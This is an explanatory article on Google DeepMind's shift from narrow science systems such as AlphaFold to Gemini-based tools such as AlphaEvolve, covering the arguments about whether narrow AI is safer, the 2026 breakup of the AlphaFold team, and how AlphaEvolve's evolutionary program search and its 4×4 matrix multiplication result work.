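# Google DeepMind's science work on Gemini, and whether it ends the difference between narrow and general AI

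## What was DeepMind's earlier approach to science, and why was it thought safer?

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. Demis Hassabis co-founded its predecessor, DeepMind, in 2010, and Google bought the London company in 2014. It became known to the public through AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and later through AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Each program does one job, but since 2023 much of the laboratory's science has run on Gemini, the general model behind Google's products, which can also write software and hold a conversation.

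One argument about safety is that AI built for particular scientific problems can bring much of what people want from the technology, with less danger than AI that can attempt almost anything. AlphaFold fits this description well. It is much less obvious whether a scientific system that uses Gemini does.

### Choosing the problem

DeepMind's earlier method began with choosing a suitable problem. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Hassabis explained that such a problem has an enormous space of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either a lot of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Go easily meets these criteria because it has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, every game ends in a win or a loss, and a program can make its own data by playing against itself. DeepMind's researchers would train a neural network on the domain and then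 use it to guide a search towards high-scoring solutions, since an unguided search would never finish.

Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi noted in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021), an outside review of the system, that biology rarely has a clear measure of success. Protein structure was an exception. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and what it does in the body depends heavily on that shape. Biologists can read the sequence of the chain cheaply, but working out the shape by experiment can take years for a single protein. In his lecture, Hassabis put the number of possible shapes for a typical chain at about 10³⁰⁰. But decades of laboratory work had left some 170,000 solved structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and anyone could score a prediction by comparing it with the experimental structure.

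Hassabis had heard about the protein-folding problem as an undergraduate in the 1990s. He recalled in Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved* that work on it began "roughly the day after" the team came home from the match against Lee Sedol. DeepMind also built separate systems to read retinal scans, contain the plasma in a fusion reactor, multiply matrices faster, find new materials and forecast the weather.

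### AlphaFold 2

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough. Its main input is the amino acid sequence of one protein. Standard search software finds related sequences from other organisms and lines them up in a table, with one row for each sequence and one column for each position in the chain. The table gives clues about the protein's shape, because positions that tend to change together across many species are probably close to each other in the folded protein. If experimenters have already solved the structure of a similar protein, the network can use it as a template. The network outputs 3D coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen, plus a score for each amino acid that estimates how accurate that part of the prediction is.

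The network first runs a stack of 48 processing blocks that update two grids of numbers, one for the table of sequences and one for the pairs of positions in the chain. The designers built some geometry into the second grid. The distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, so the network revises its entry for each pair using the other two sides of such triangles. A second module then turns the grids into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a free-floating rigid body, starts with all of them at a single point, and computes a rotation and a shift for each one. The whole network runs several times, each time with its previous result fed back in.

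The team trained the network on structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by 30 April 2018. Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures its error. The main loss aligned the predicted protein with the real one at each amino acid in turn and penalised the distances between predicted and true atom positions, capping how much any one distance could count. Because solved structures were scarce, the team also used an early version of the network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences, then trained the final version on a mixture of these predictions and real structures. The initial training took about a week on 128 cores of Google's own chips, and fine-tuning took another four days.

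The test was an outside competition, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which the biologist John Moult has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. This means that nobody can look up the answers and a network cannot have memorised them. Entrants see only the sequences and have about three weeks to send in predictions.

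CASP's main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the protein that a prediction gets right. A score of 70 means the overall shape is correct, a score of 90 means the atomic details are also correct, and a score above 95 means the prediction is as good as an experiment. AlphaFold 2's median score in the 2020 round was 92.4. On the hardest targets, which have no detectable relatives among known structures, the best median was about 40 in 2016. The first AlphaFold raised it to 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 raised it to 87 in 2020.

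Jumper and colleagues also reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. Their measure excludes the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each protein, which probably explains why Bouatta and colleagues give a higher median of about 1.6. The organisers declared the problem solved, though AlphaFold 2 did poorly on five of roughly 100 targets. Three of those five were pieces of larger complexes, where neighbouring proteins help to determine the shape.

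A network like this cannot be used for other work. It accepts only amino acid sequences and protein structures, and it produces only atomic coordinates and estimates of their accuracy. It had trouble even with problems close to its own. Accuracy fell sharply when the search found fewer than about 30 related sequences, and Bouatta and colleagues pointed out that predicting a protein's final shape does not explain how the protein folds into it. DeepMind built another system, AlphaFold 3, to model other biological molecules.

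A practical benefit of this narrowness was that DeepMind could work out nearly all the answers in advance, which is hard to imagine for a chatbot. Researchers in this field had traditionally set up a server and let biologists submit sequences. In a 2021 meeting, Hassabis calculated on his phone that running all of the roughly 200 million known proteins, at ten seconds each, would take a year with enough machines. DeepMind then ran them all and put the results in a free database.

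### Narrow systems and general models

AlphaFold 2 is a narrow AI system, meaning it was trained for one task or one kind of data and can do little else. A general model is trained on broad data and can attempt many unrelated tasks. Google's Gemini, first released in December 2023, is a family of general models. Frontier models are the most capable general models.

A general model on its own takes in text or images and produces a response. Most scientific systems that use one add a scaffold, which is software that prompts the model, stores its outputs, calls other programs and determines what happens next. With a suitable scaffold, the model can work as an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. AlphaFold 2 also has helper programs, which search the sequence databases before the prediction and tidy up the geometry afterwards, but they follow a fixed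 routine and don't pursue a goal.

An evaluator is a program that automatically scores a proposed solution. In Go, it can score a game by applying the rules. In CASP, it can apply the scoring formula once an experimenter has provided the true structure. When Hassabis asks for a clear measure of success, he is in practice asking for an evaluator. Several of DeepMind's Gemini-based systems depend on evaluators as heavily as the narrow systems did.

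### The merger with Google Brain

On 20 April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that DeepMind would merge with the Brain team, an AI group within Google Research, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis led the new unit as chief executive. Jeff Dean, who had headed Brain, became chief scientist and reported directly to Pichai, who put him in charge of the most critical technical projects. The Decoder reported that the first would be a series of powerful models that handle several kinds of data. According to Alba and Love (2023), the merger was Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in AI. Hassabis told staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023) that building "ever more capable and general AI" safely required faster work and simpler decisions. *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026) recounts that on 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up the chief executive's title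 to become chairman, Dean announced his departure, and the chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took charge.

### The safer-path argument

The case for building systems like AlphaFold, and for holding off on general AI, seldom appears in one piece. Put together from what its supporters have said, it runs roughly like this:

1. Much of the good that people hope to get from AI consists of solutions to specific problems, such as finding drugs, designing materials or producing clean energy.
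2. Narrow systems can solve many of those problems, so nobody has to wait for general AI to get the benefits.
3. The gravest dangers come from AI that can do a great many things, that acts on its own, and whose work people cannot check.
4. A narrow scientific system is not like that. It can do little outside its task, people can test what it produces, and it takes no action in the world.
5. Building such a system does not bring general AI any closer.
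6. So building AI for specific scientific problems brings large benefits with less danger than building general AI.

Premises 4 and 5 together depend on the systems themselves having four properties, and AlphaFold 2 illustrates each one.

A system with limited ability can be misused in fewer ways. Someone with bad intentions could use AlphaFold 2 to predict protein shapes, but not to break into a bank or plan an attack. Some risk remains, since knowledge of proteins might also help a malicious biologist. DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts in biosecurity and bioethics about whether AlphaFold's benefits outweighed its risks.

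Output is checkable if people can find out whether it is right without trusting the system that produced it. Researchers can check AlphaFold 2's predictions by experiment. Nobody can run experiments on all 200 million proteins, but CASP and later tests show how often the predictions are right, and the network's confidence scores track its accuracy fairly well. Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between confidence and accuracy across 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data.

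Limited action means that the system does nothing in the world. AlphaFold 2 produces a file of coordinates, and a scientist decides what to do with it. The distinction is an old one in writing on AI safety, where a "tool AI" contrasts with an agent. EA Forum's *Tool AI* entry records the claim that tools pose fewer risks than agents, and that some people have therefore proposed them as a way to solve the alignment problem, or to avoid it altogether. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend.)

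The last property, no gain to general AI, concerns the research behind a system more than the system itself. Building a harmless program could still do indirect harm if its makers learned from the work how to build a dangerous one, or if the work funded the attempt. The safety argument assumes that this happens little, if at all.

### Who makes the argument

In 2025 Hassabis told The Guardian that, given his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". When the interviewer Cleo Abram asked him about the remark in April 2026, he stood by it and described the plan he had once had in mind. The best scientists would have worked towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a joint effort like CERN, the European physics laboratory, making sure they understood each step before taking the next. That might have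 taken a decade or two longer, but in the meantime narrow systems would have given people cures, new materials and new sources of energy.

Of the four properties, he was clearest about limited ability, saying that AlphaFold serves one purpose "and only that purpose". He touched on checking when he described drug design, where researchers search among candidate compounds on a computer and test the final ones in a wet lab, though he presented this mainly as a way to save time. He did not explicitly say that narrow systems are safer because they do not act, but one of his two main worries about AI was that increasingly autonomous systems might escape their guardrails. The other was misuse by people. He also did not claim that narrow work leaves general AI unchanged. In his plan the two would have continued side by side, and the narrow systems might have used algorithms developed for AGI.

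He also saw advantages in what happened instead. Progress has been faster, the public has had time to get used to the technology, and millions of users have found faults that in-house testing would miss.

The physicist Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, goes further than Hassabis, who wanted to build AGI slowly. Tegmark does not want anyone to build it. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports that at a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2024, he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" and argued for tool AI, by which he meant powerful technology for specific problems such as curing diseases. Many people in the audience raised their hands when he asked who wanted AI to help cure diseases, but nobody did for AI that would make humanity economically obsolete.

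Tegmark used biotechnology as an analogy to answer critics who doubt that society can have the good kind of AI without the bad. Society can get vaccines without permitting human cloning, he argued. It sets safety standards, and companies find ways to meet them. He wanted the United States and China each to adopt binding standards for AI and then press other countries to do the same. *The Hopium Wars*, his essay from the month before, argued that if the United States raced China to AGI, the only winners would be machines.

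Tegmark's version of tool AI relies on limited ability and on control. Other advocates share this emphasis; Anthony Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* defines tool AI as a controllable tool for human use. But Tegmark wants to check the tool itself. In his scheme, people write down exactly what the tool must and must not do. A powerful AI that nobody trusts then writes the tool's code, together with a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification. People need not understand the code or the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding it. This is a much stricter standard than AlphaFold 2 meets, since confidence in AlphaFold rests on a record of tests. It also means that a very capable AI could write a narrow tool.

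Tegmark said little directly about the remaining property, no gain to general AI. He argued that society can have tools without AGI, and he relied on law to prevent AGI. His position is consistent with tools helping people who want to build AGI, as long as the law stops them from building it. So neither he nor Hassabis defended premise 5, although the argument is much weaker without it.

DeepMind's stated aim from the start was general intelligence, and it never adopted the safer path as its policy. Hassabis and Manyika (2024) defined general intelligence as a system able to perform almost any cognitive task at a human level. In the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis recalled that the founders used to describe the mission in two steps: solve artificial intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. AlphaFold arrived before the first step was complete.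 Its trained network was narrow, but Hassabis considered the approach behind it very general, the same for finding a molecule as for finding a move in Go. He also did not expect the narrow systems to last forever. In January 2025 he told Semafor that AlphaFold had needed its own architecture, and that many deep scientific problems would be like that "for a little while".

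## Why did Google DeepMind move its science onto Gemini?

The move took about three years. Google first committed its AI researchers and their computing power to one general model, Gemini, and DeepMind's science group then built tools on it. Over the same period, the team that had made AlphaFold dispersed. By August 2026, the person who had been leading the work on Gemini was running Google DeepMind day to day.

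### One model instead of several

Before the 2023 merger, Jeff Dean was helping to steer a line of large general models called PaLM at Google, while Oriol Vinyals led similar work at DeepMind. Dean thought it was silly to divide the work. In a 2026 conversation that The Transcript Desk published as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, he recalled arguing in a half-page memo that Google was splitting its best ideas and its computing power between teams that hardly worked together. He wanted one team and one model. The name Gemini, Latin for "twins", refers to the two groups.

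The other leaders of the project gave similar reasons. Noam Shazeer said that one very large model can do many things, but that building it takes more people and computing power than a small team has. Vinyals had expected a single strong model to surpass many of the separate ones already in Google's products. Koray Kavukcuoglu said that research had changed. Ten years earlier it had been more academic, and exploration had mattered more than how teams were organised, but Gemini needed "a focused operation", with many researchers on one project.

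These are mostly reasons for building the strongest possible general model, and they have little to do with science. Dean did say he wanted the model to learn from genomic sequences and chemical structures as well as text and video, but only three years after the decision. His reason was that even a little data of this kind makes a model much better at handling more of it later.

Google was also in a hurry. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that the company declared a "code red" in late 2022, when OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT made it fear for its search business.

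After the merger, Google kept moving teams into the new unit. In 2024 it transferred the Google Research staff who built models, which Sundar Pichai said would concentrate the work that needs the most computing power, according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. The team behind the Gemini chatbot followed later that year, as Mobile World Live reported in *Google moves Gemini AI team to DeepMind*. The teams that run the tools for outside developers joined in January 2025, according to Neowin's *More teams are merging into Google DeepMind*. The laboratory, which was famous for choosing its own research problems, was now also responsible for an app and a developer platform.

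Not everyone liked this. While the first Gemini was still in development, former employees told Sifted that they did not know how the push for products would affect DeepMind's research teams. Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed about two dozen Google employees in June 2024. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*, some researchers were frustrated by guidelines they felt managers had forced on them, and two people spoke of fatigue.

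### Gemini for Science

Pushmeet Kohli founded and leads DeepMind's AI for Science team, which had overseen much of the narrow work. The team also built AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to find new algorithms. Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* presents AlphaEvolve as a new paradigm. So the science team was itself turning to general models.

In May 2026 Google grouped AlphaEvolve and several related systems under one name. In the launch announcement, *Gemini for Science*, Kohli and Yossi Matias, who runs Google Research, predicted that the next great advances in science would come from "general agents" useful in every field rather than "narrow, specialized models". Five years earlier, AlphaFold had been the laboratory's best evidence that such advances would come from specialized models.

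The launch offered three experimental tools, which Google opened gradually to people who registered their interest:

- Hypothesis Generation uses Co-Scientist, a system in which several AI agents propose hypotheses, debate them and rank them in a tournament. The researcher first works with it to define the problem, and its claims come with links to the literature.
- Computational Discovery uses AlphaEvolve and another system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). It writes thousands of variations of a program and scores them, so that a scientist can try out many ways of modelling, say, an epidemic or the output of solar panels.
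- Literature Insights uses NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with a collection of documents. It searches papers, arranges what it finds in tables and answers questions about them.

Another product, Science Skills, gives an agent access to more than 30 life-science databases and tools, including the AlphaFold database and AlphaGenome, DeepMind's specialised model for DNA. Google's own researchers used Science Skills to do an analysis in minutes that normally takes hours, and got new ideas about how mutations in the gene AK2 cause a rare disease. AlphaFold still supplies the protein structures, and the general model decides when to look one up and how to use it.

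Google was also selling the technology through its cloud business, which was offering versions to companies in a private preview. Kohli is chief scientist of Google Cloud as well as a vice president of Google DeepMind. The chemical company BASF was using AlphaEvolve to improve its supply chains, and the drug maker Daiichi Sankyo was using Co-Scientist in its research. By contrast, Hassabis gave AlphaFold away, a decision that reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*.

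Kohli and Matias wrote about responsible development mainly as a matter of getting the science right. They cited more than 100 partner institutions and testers ranging from PhD students to Nobel laureates. They did not discuss whether general agents might be more dangerous than the narrow models they were moving away from.

### The AlphaFold team breaks up

On 29 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. According to The Decoder's summary, *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, the newspaper found that DeepMind had moved most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors to other work over the previous year, and that nearly a quarter of the authors who had been full-time staff had left the company. The newspaper drew on its own analysis of job moves and on people familiar with the matter, according to PYMNTS's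 *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Neither The Decoder nor PYMNTS gives a head count.

DeepMind confirmed the moves. Some researchers had gone to Gemini projects, others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics, and others to Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that Alphabet, Google's parent, spun out of DeepMind in 2021. These moves are very different. A researcher who designs enzymes is still applying AI to proteins, and one who joins Isomorphic Labs is helping to turn AlphaFold's science into drugs. The Decoder and PYMNTS don't report how many people went to each.

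Kohli told the Financial Times that "our strategy over the last nine years has been to focus on grand challenges," with a concrete goal for every project, but that "the strategy has evolved." The Decoder took this to mean that DeepMind was abandoning the approach. In PYMNTS's paraphrase, Kohli said more cautiously that DeepMind was now *also* building Gemini-powered systems to help scientists and perhaps one day automate parts of their work, while competing with OpenAI and Anthropic to build agents. In May, he had put his name to the stronger claim that the new era would not come from narrow models at all.

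DeepMind's replies made the break-up sound less sudden. A spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, while the Financial Times dated most of them to the past year. Both could be roughly right, since nobody has published a list. The dates matter because a researcher who changed projects before August 2025 was not responding to the trouble Gemini ran into in 2026. Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team* reported the company as saying that many of the researchers were still driving advances across Google, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs. The public database and prediction server stayed open.

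John Jumper began leading the AlphaFold team six months after finishing his PhD. Earlier in 2026 he and another AlphaFold researcher, Jonas Adler, moved to "Code Strike", an internal team that was trying to make Gemini as good at programming as Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In June he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic after nearly nine years at DeepMind, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, decided to join him. One DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that all three had been "instrumental, important, core members" and that colleagues were surprised to see them go.

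The scientist who had led DeepMind's most successful narrow project spent part of his last months there working on a general model's coding skills. He then joined another company that builds general models, which had launched Claude Science, its own product for biology and drug discovery, that same year. Employees who spoke to Nolan attributed the wider run of departures to aggressive recruiting by rivals, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting rich from shares in companies that had not yet gone public.

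### Hassabis hands over

On 5 August 2026, a week after the Financial Times report, Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job and became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu took daily control, without the title of chief executive, as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai.

Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes the three men's memos to staff. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture". Kavukcuoglu promised the mission would not change, but said his main concern was "delivering on our ambitious Gemini roadmap" and that the laboratory had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". Pichai called for faster work at the frontier and said there had never been a more important moment to shape the future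 of AGI and science.

None of them blamed Gemini's delays, and neither did Google, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) gives some support to Hassabis's own account, citing two people familiar with his thinking who said that nobody had pushed him out. He had been handing Gemini over to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year, and he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive rather than a scientist.

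The engineers who talked to Nolan thought DeepMind was losing its independence. It no longer had a chief executive, and its new head worked in California instead of London. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

The analyst Holger Mueller argued in SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams* (2026) that Gemini had matured to the point where it needed a manager more than a scientist, and that Alphabet's most disruptive ideas might now come from its other businesses and investments, where its scientific leaders were going. This probably understates the scientific background of Kavukcuoglu, who studied under the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and joined DeepMind in its early days. But Mueller's point about where the leaders were going is fair. Hassabis was to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, and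 Dean was leaving to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Dean said that outside a public company he could make decisions that were not purely in a company's financial interest.

### Had DeepMind simply finished?

Two outside experts saw nothing strange in the end of the AlphaFold team. John Moult, the CASP organiser, told Scientific American that it was "not surprising". He said DeepMind had picked protein structure because it could tell clearly whether it had succeeded, and that once it had, it needed another mission. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group developed some of the methods that led to AlphaFold, said she would have done the same because she saw no reason to carry on once the work was done.

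DeepMind also regarded the job as done. In *AlphaFold*, a retrospective on the system's first five years, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) stated that AlphaFold 2 had "solved the protein structure prediction problem". The field also no longer depends on the old team. In 2024 DeepMind released the code for running AlphaFold 3 and let academic researchers use the trained network, and other groups have since built their own versions. Moult doubted that breaking up the team would do serious harm.

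This account fits the dates well. If many of the researchers moved before August 2025, they did so after AlphaFold 3 came out, when a team that had finished its main work would naturally split up. It also fits the people who went to fusion, genomics or enzymes, because they were taking up the next hard problem, much as DeepMind had once moved from Go to proteins.

But DeepMind had solved protein structure prediction only by the standard of the CASP benchmark. Many proteins work as parts of larger complexes or switch between shapes, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes and how other molecules will bind to the proteins. Moult said that "a whole string of these problems" remained, so a laboratory that wanted another grand challenge could have found one in the same field.

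More importantly, AlphaFold's success was, if anything, a reason to keep organising research around grand challenges. Moult and Marks explain why DeepMind no longer needed an AlphaFold team, but not why Kohli's strategy changed or why Jumper ended up working on code.

### Is a general model the better scientific tool?

Kohli and Matias explained the strategy by arguing that knowledge is growing too fast for individual scientists to see the whole picture, and that general agents can take over slow and complex tasks in any field.

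A good argument for the move is that few problems met the conditions for DeepMind's old method, such as a clear measure of success, and each one that did needed a dedicated team, sometimes for years. Nobody can build a system like AlphaFold for most of a scientist's daily work, such as reading papers, coming up with a hypothesis or writing the code for an unfamiliar analysis, but a general model can attempt all of these. Improving Gemini may also improve every tool that uses it.

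"Better" here means more widely useful. Kohli and Matias did not claim that Gemini predicts protein structures more accurately than AlphaFold, which they credited with helping more than 3 million researchers. Their case for general agents would hold even if Gemini predicted them poorly, as long as it could look up AlphaFold's predictions.

This was still a forecast by people whose company sells access to Gemini, and the tools they launched in May 2026 were prototypes. Nature published the papers on Co-Scientist and ERA on the same day, so the announcement had research behind it. Dean's new company is also some evidence, because he gave up a senior post at Google to work on automating research. Anthropic's Claude Science is weaker evidence, since Anthropic has the same commercial reason as Google to find scientific uses for a general model.

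The bigger difficulty is that when Google pooled its researchers at the start of 2023, Gemini did not exist and no general model had a scientific result to compare with AlphaFold's. The usefulness of general models therefore cannot be the main reason Google rebuilt its AI research around a single model, though it can explain what Kohli's team later did with Gemini.

### Did the race over Gemini take the resources?

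Competition explains that earlier decision much better. Google merged its laboratories a few months after the code red, and Gemini's leaders talked about scale, products and the waste of dividing computing power. Google was under the same pressure in 2026. It unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised to release it in June, but missed that date and another in mid-July, and had still not released it in early August. Three DeepMind engineers blamed a failure to prioritize coding. One said the mistake dated from the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Albergotti put the company about six months behind the leaders in coding at the time of the reshuffle.

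This accounts for Jumper's transfer. The Decoder describes Code Strike as an attempt to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Better coding would also help science, because AlphaEvolve and ERA both work by writing programs, but a company in less of a hurry would have had little reason to put two of its leading protein researchers on Code Strike.

Whether Gemini drew resources away from science more generally is harder to establish. One engineer, who asked not to be named, told Nolan that when something at Google underperforms, the usual response is a "huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". The engineer was describing the company's general habits, and Nolan gives no figure for the computing power or jobs that science lost. Google also kept paying for work on fusion, genomics and enzymes, which would have been obvious projects to cut if it had wanted to put everything into the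 race.

AI companies had also begun competing in science, with Google and Anthropic both offering general models to biologists. Building a science tool on Gemini can spread the cost of a model that Google has to build anyway, and it gives Google Cloud something to sell. The commercial and scientific reasons both favored the move, so it is difficult to say how much each counted.

In April 2026, the month before the Gemini for Science launch, Hassabis, the head of the laboratory, was still telling Cleo Abram that he would have preferred a slower path, with more systems like AlphaFold along the way. He would have had much less to regret if he had thought that general models were simply the better way to do science. His remarks suggest that the pace, and the decision to put Gemini at the centre of everything, owed more to competition than to scientific judgement.

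## How does AlphaEvolve work, and what has it discovered?

AlphaEvolve is the closest of Google DeepMind's Gemini-based science systems to the lab's older method of searching a huge space of possible solutions for ones that score well. It searches through computer programs. Gemini rewrites a program, an evaluator runs and scores the new version, and the better versions become starting points for more rewriting.

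### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

DeepMind tried a simpler version of this in 2023 with a system called FunSearch. It also paired a language model with an evaluator, and it searched for a program that generates a solution rather than for the solution itself.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines, to explain the advantage of searching among short programs. The goal is a graph with 50 points and as many lines as possible, but no triangles or loops of four lines. The standard approach is to start with a random graph and keep adding or removing lines as long as the score improves. This often gets stuck at a messy graph that no small change can improve, even though much better graphs exist. A search among short programs is more likely to avoid these messy graphs,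 because most of them have no short description as code, whereas the best graph does, like many good mathematical objects.

FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line, but it worked on a small scale. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper that introduced the new system, reports that FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. It needed millions of samples from a small language model, and a larger model didn't help. Each candidate had to take no more than 20 minutes to test on one processor.

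AlphaEvolve can rewrite a whole file of several hundred lines, in any programming language, and spend hours of parallel computing on one candidate. It needs only thousands of samples. It also works better with a stronger model, so it can benefit from improvements to Gemini that are unrelated to science. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) considered the basic idea the same as FunSearch's and counted thirteen mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve had succeeded, compared with four for FunSearch.

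### The loop

A user first supplies a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluator. The problem statement is in ordinary language and goes into Gemini's prompt. The starting program has to run, but it can be very crude. The user marks the parts of it that Gemini may change. The evaluator runs each candidate program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. In the graph puzzle, it would check the candidate's graph for forbidden loops and return the number of lines in that graph.

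AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps, many of them in parallel:

1. It draws a "parent" program from its database, along with some other past programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, the problem statement and some instructions. The user can add equations or research papers. The software can also vary the wording at random, and Gemini can suggest instructions of its own, which evolve in a separate database.
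3. Gemini proposes edits to the parent. Each edit quotes an exact piece of the current code and gives its replacement, and the software applies the edits to make a "child" program.
4. The evaluator runs the child and scores it. To save computing power, the user can arrange the tests from easy to hard, so that a child that fails an easy test never reaches the expensive ones.
5. If the child is promising, it goes into the database with its scores.

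The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was faster and produced most of the ideas, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally produced a better one. All the progress during a run is in the stock of programs that AlphaEvolve uses to build its prompts, because the models themselves are not updated.

If AlphaEvolve always picked the highest-scoring program as the parent, its database would soon fill up with near copies of one program, and the search would stall. Novikov and colleagues drew on two standard remedies. One, called MAP-Elites, sorts programs into classes by their features and keeps the best program in each class. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. A long program with a modest score can then survive because it is the best long program so far. The other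 remedy divides the programs into "islands" that evolve mostly separately, so that an early success on one island doesn't take over the rest.

Scoring programs on several measures can help too, even when the user cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues suspected that programs good at different things give Gemini more varied examples to work from.

For most mathematical problems, the researchers had Gemini write programs that *search for* a good object instead of programs that directly construct one, because calling Gemini takes much more time and computing power than testing a graph. Each search program gets a fixed time, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so one call to Gemini can set off millions of quick trials. Programs that make big, rough improvements tend to do best early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments do best later. The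 search programs are often hard to interpret, but people can still study the final object.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Computers do this constantly in graphics and AI. To get one entry of the product, you multiply each number in a row of the first matrix by the matching number in a column of the second, then add up the results. The product of two 2×2 matrices has four entries, and each takes two multiplications, for a total of eight.

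In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. If the first matrix has entries a₁₁, a₁₂, a₂₁ and a₂₂, and the second has entries b₁₁ to b₂₂, the seven products are:

- p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

Adding and subtracting these gives all four entries of the answer. The top right entry, for example, is p₁ + p₂, which expands to a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The middle terms cancel and leave a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is correct.

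Strassen's method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so you can multiply two 4×4 matrices by cutting each into four 2×2 blocks and using his formulas on the blocks. This takes seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven multiplications of individual entries, for a total of 49. The standard method takes 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48.

The saving of one multiplication in 49 compounds as matrices get larger. A 16×16 matrix is a 4×4 matrix of 4×4 blocks, so multiplying two of them takes 48 × 48 multiplications instead of 49 × 49. For matrices with 1,024 rows, the new method needs about 255 million multiplications, almost 10 per cent fewer than the 282 million or so that Strassen's method needs. Making the matrix four times as wide multiplies the work by 48 instead of 49. The work for a matrix with n rows therefore grows roughly as n raised to the power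 log₄48, or about 2.7925, compared with log₄49, or about 2.8074, for Strassen's method.

Finding such a method means finding 2,304 weights that satisfy 4,096 equations exactly. Each of the 48 products multiplies a weighted sum of the first matrix's 16 entries by a weighted sum of the second's, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the products.

Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard program to improve. The program starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each version on several sizes of matrix, from several random starts. It scored each version on the fewest products reached and on how many starts reached that number. It also rounded every weight to the nearest whole or half number, so that an approximate method could not pass.

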